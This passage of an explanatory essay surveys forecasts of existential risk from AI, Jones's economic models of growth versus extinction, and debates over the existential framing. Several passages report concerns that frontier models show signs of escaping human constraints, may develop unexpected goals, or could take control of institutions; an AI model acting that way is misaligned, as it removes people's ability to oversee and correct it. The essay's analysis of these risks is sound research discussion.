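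Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so these results don't show that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. Both groups had been too optimistic about clean-energy technology. Participants with better short-term records didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

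The researchers in the 2023 survey made a larger mistake. They estimated that AI would have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Their forecasts also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

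These errors are good evidence that experts underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. They are weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, because powerful AI could arrive early and still be safe. But someone who expected powerful AI around 2050 should reconsider their estimate of the risk in the next ten years.

### The same forecasters, different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued its work with a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions asked in May and June 2026, which were about disasters of very different sizes.

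The smaller event was one driven by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The larger event was a catastrophe as the tournament had defined it, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people (about 830 million today) within five years. The institute asked for two forecasts of this catastrophe, one assuming that AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030 and the other assuming that by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

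| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress (median expert) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress (median expert) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel produced figures from 0.08% to 62%, depending on the outcome, the date and the condition. A journalist could report almost any of them as experts' estimate of the risk of an AI disaster, but none is an estimate of existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and a permanent loss of control that killed no one wouldn't count toward these figures.

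To get an overall probability from the last column, a reader would also need the probability of rapid progress. Ignoring anything in between, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and a 75% chance would give 8%. The institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. In 2025 it reported the answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave the scenario. This was a mistake, because an expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous, and that about a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, would also have answered about 23%. A reader pointed out the error in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the report.

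### Where forecasters disagree

People who agree on what counts as a catastrophe and on the deadline can still disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will be misaligned, and whether people could stop it or recover.

Klainerman, a mathematician, mainly disagrees about the first of these. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, major improvements in AI will still require new ideas from humans. Someone with that view can put the risk of a takeover by superintelligence in the next decade near zero without any confidence that superintelligence would be safe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected AGI to arrive later than the experts did. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the experts' 9%.

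Disagreement about misalignment may partly reflect what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. More reading might raise their estimates. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the survey result doesn't show that studying the arguments makes people more accurate.

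The institute's 2026 panel disagreed about how people would respond to the danger. Some members expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such expectations can greatly change an estimate. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure but saw an 80% chance of measures that removed nearly all the danger would give an overall probability of about 14%.

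These disagreements compound when the probabilities are multiplied, as they are in Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives in time, a 20% chance that it is then dangerously misaligned and a 20% chance that people then fail to stop it. The result is 2%. If another gives 90%, 50% and 60%, the result is 27%. Their answers to each question differ by at most a factor of three, but their results differ by a factor of more than 13. Reporting the three answers separately would be much more informative than reporting only the results, because readers could then see which answer to revise when they get new evidence about, say, misalignment.

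### Whether anyone should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases of AI destroying humanity from which to estimate the risk, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. There is also no theory for calculating it, as astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and the forecasters have no record of accuracy on similar questions that would give some reason to trust it.

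Such a record would be hard to build even for ordinary rare events. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens, the second forecaster looks slightly better. But there was a 37% chance of that result even if the first was right. Telling the two apart would take several hundred such questions. Extinction could supply only one, and nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

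Shendruk likewise thinks Hubinger's figure sounds scientific without having data behind it. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the public hears a measurement when the speaker means something closer to "I can't rule this out".

AI Impacts replies that people can't avoid guessing, because every decision about whether to rush or regulate a technology depends on some view of its dangers. Suppose delaying a new model would do society 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe would do 1,000, and the delay would remove a tenth of the risk. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that allows the release is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no official states an estimate.

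This is a good argument against treating silence as neutral, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. The example also shows how precise an estimate must be to guide a decision. The choice would be the same at 3% or 12%, but the superforecasters' 0.4% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction would lead to opposite choices, and months of debate failed to close that kind of gap.

Some people compare the risk with a threshold without publishing a probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a 2026 survey of people working in national security, in which 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent might have had 1% in mind and another 30%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,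 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which they could do without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible, such as better defenses against cyberattacks. Inexpensive measures with other benefits can be justified this way without settling the probability. The case for a long halt to AI development does depend on the probability, because a halt would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a tiny risk but might be essential if the risk were 10%. Rejecting a halt because nobody can establish the probability has the same practical effect as assuming that the probability is low.

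## What calling a risk existential changes

Governments have to decide what to do about AI without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. For most dangers, they can act on a rough guess and correct it when something goes wrong. If the first serious failure could be permanent, they may not get that chance, so they have to rely much more on what they can work out beforehand.

### Acting before the evidence is in

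For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer to watch for problems and tighten safeguards when they appear, partly because acting earlier can backfire. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But the American government removed its controls on fares and routes while keeping its safety rules, so the example is little help in deciding whether regulators can wait for accidents before making safety rules.

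For severe harm, they recommend precaution, which means acting on a danger before anyone has seen it happen, as physicists did when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Precaution leads to what they call an "evidence dilemma". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policies based on limited evidence might be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society vulnerable.

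Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new product has a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 100 units of harm before its maker fixed it. The expected harm from waiting is 10 units, so a safeguard that costs the equivalent of 15 units isn't worth buying in advance. If the flaw would instead destroy everything of value from then on, say 10,000 units, the expected harm from waiting is 1,000. The same safeguard is worth buying even if it has only a 2% chance of working, since 2% of 1,000 is 20. Permanence can therefore justify measures that will probably be useless. It doesn't justify measures that increase the danger, and with weak evidence it can be hard to tell the two apart.

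Shah and colleagues prepare for dangers that could arise from improvements they can already foresee, and leave more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence, to later research. This approach relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI won't suddenly become far more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. They allow that progress could still be fast. If AI systems began to automate AI research, the next danger could become foreseeable only shortly before it arrived, so they favor safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing training methods.

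Governments can also ease the dilemma by gathering evidence sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to it by examining public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 ways to do this and find that the United States, China, the European Union and four other countries could all do substantially more.

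They also warn that demanding strong evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but they don't show that the evidence about AI is as strong as the evidence about smoking was. Researchers could also learn about smoking by counting deaths, which wouldn't be possible after human extinction.

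### A gamble between growth and extinction

Precaution also has a downside, because safe AI might make people much richer and healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. He says he aims to see which assumptions matter, not to give an exact answer.

In the simplest case, advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration and chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

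growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life, in years of consumption

At first, the right side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% on the left, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable compared with further growth. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which makes the two sides equal.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma), which is higher when the value falls faster. In the table, c is consumption compared with today's, and being dead counts as zero.

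| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| Consumption when people should stop | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

The AI is equally productive and equally dangerous in both columns, so γ accounts for the whole difference. If γ is 2, well-being is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become, so they have little to gain and should accept little risk. If γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and a one-in-three chance of extinction can seem worth accepting in order to consume 55 times as much.

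Even the bolder conclusion depends on the assumed yearly risk. At 2%, the right side of the inequality starts at 12%, and nobody should use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is correct. One decision about AI would also apply to both rich and poor people, but Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

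| | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people could accept a 29% risk in exchange for 10% growth. Longer lives are worth much more here because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

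In these calculations, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. The loss of all later generations, which is what makes extinction existential, affects the acceptable risk only through the weight given to the future. Giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can push it above 90% if AI does, because every later generation would also live longer.

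The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks because it assumes that the only alternative to adopting AI now is never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* adds the options of pausing and of growing without AI, and finds that they weaken the case for accepting high risks. People whom AI could have saved would die during a pause, but everyone born later could still benefit from AI, which extinction would make impossible.

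### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than US yearly output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

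In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This very large sum for a reduction of a third of a percentage point follows mainly from the value that agencies already put on lives.

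The least certain assumption is how much the spending would achieve. If it could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would fall to 5.9%. If it could remove only a tenth, or if the original risk were 0.1%, it would be best to spend nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero. Someone who wants a large safety budget therefore has to show both that the risk is real and that the money would reduce it.

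This calculation counts only people alive now, so it would apply equally to a disease with a 1% chance of killing everyone in one country. Adding a single future generation as large as today's raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A government that gave full weight to everyone who might ever live might have to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation, which a democratic government couldn't do. On this view, calling a risk existential adds to an already strong case for preventing it.

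### From one sentence to a party journal

Public use of the framing grew quickly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI a "global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't include a probability, a date or a policy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign.

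A UK House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* The committee still thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

By 2026, similar language had reached the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. In November it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on meeting the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people didn't expect, and that this might even threaten human survival. When Anthropic researchers warned of extinction that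 September, Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The warning ends a list of dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan uses the list to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then criticizes unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries that bypass the United Nations, and complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models. The warning therefore supports positions that suit China in its rivalry with the United States. It may still be sincere, but an essay in a party journal doesn't bind any developer.

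American companies' warnings raise the same question about motives. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not using it as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

### Whether the framing distracts from present harms

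The oldest complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called such talk fearmongering and asked people to discuss "actual risks" instead. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people can care about both. He added that the editorial ignored how risk management works, since worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities.

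Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

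The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

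This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to two jobs at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

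Warning of extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction hadn't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate the danger to their own lives. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* defends the existential framing on different grounds, arguing that one worry about AI seldom crowds out another.

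### Companies and concentrated power

Critics also complain that the framing helps AI companies, since a product that could end the world sounds impressive to investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear, and extra investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be a distraction. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are a reason to check the evidence elsewhere but don't settle whether the warning is true.

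The worry that calling a risk existential could concentrate power is harder to dismiss. The claim that a technology could kill everyone can be used to justify restricting it to a few trusted companies or governments, perhaps in secret. Davidson's work on coups suggests that wide access to AI is one of the main protections against a small group seizing control, so these restrictions could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which is also an existential catastrophe on most definitions. Anyone arguing for such restrictions on existential grounds needs to consider both risks.

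### Preparing without assuming superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) try to take AI's effects seriously without building policy around superintelligence. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs.

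Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every such obstacle, so the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they want a wide range of defenses, with alignment as only one part. They consider society's resilience the most neglected part. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on keeping those models from dangerous people.

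Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which objected to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It argues that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous changes, which makes work on governance and alignment urgent. The remark about popularity is beside the point, since frightening ideas can also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth.

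A better reply is that many of the obstacles restrain only people and companies that follow rules. Clinical trials slow a drug company because it needs permission to sell its drugs, but a misaligned system or a terrorist wouldn't ask for permission. Physical limits, such as the time needed to build a factory, would slow everyone. Resilience also helps most with disasters that leave people able to respond. It could make an attack less likely to cause an unrecoverable collapse, but it would do less against AI systems that had already taken control of the institutions that organize the response.

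The two sides differ partly in how soon they think AI could automate AI research, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing this assumption. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, there would be less reason to expect a long period for observing and correcting problems.
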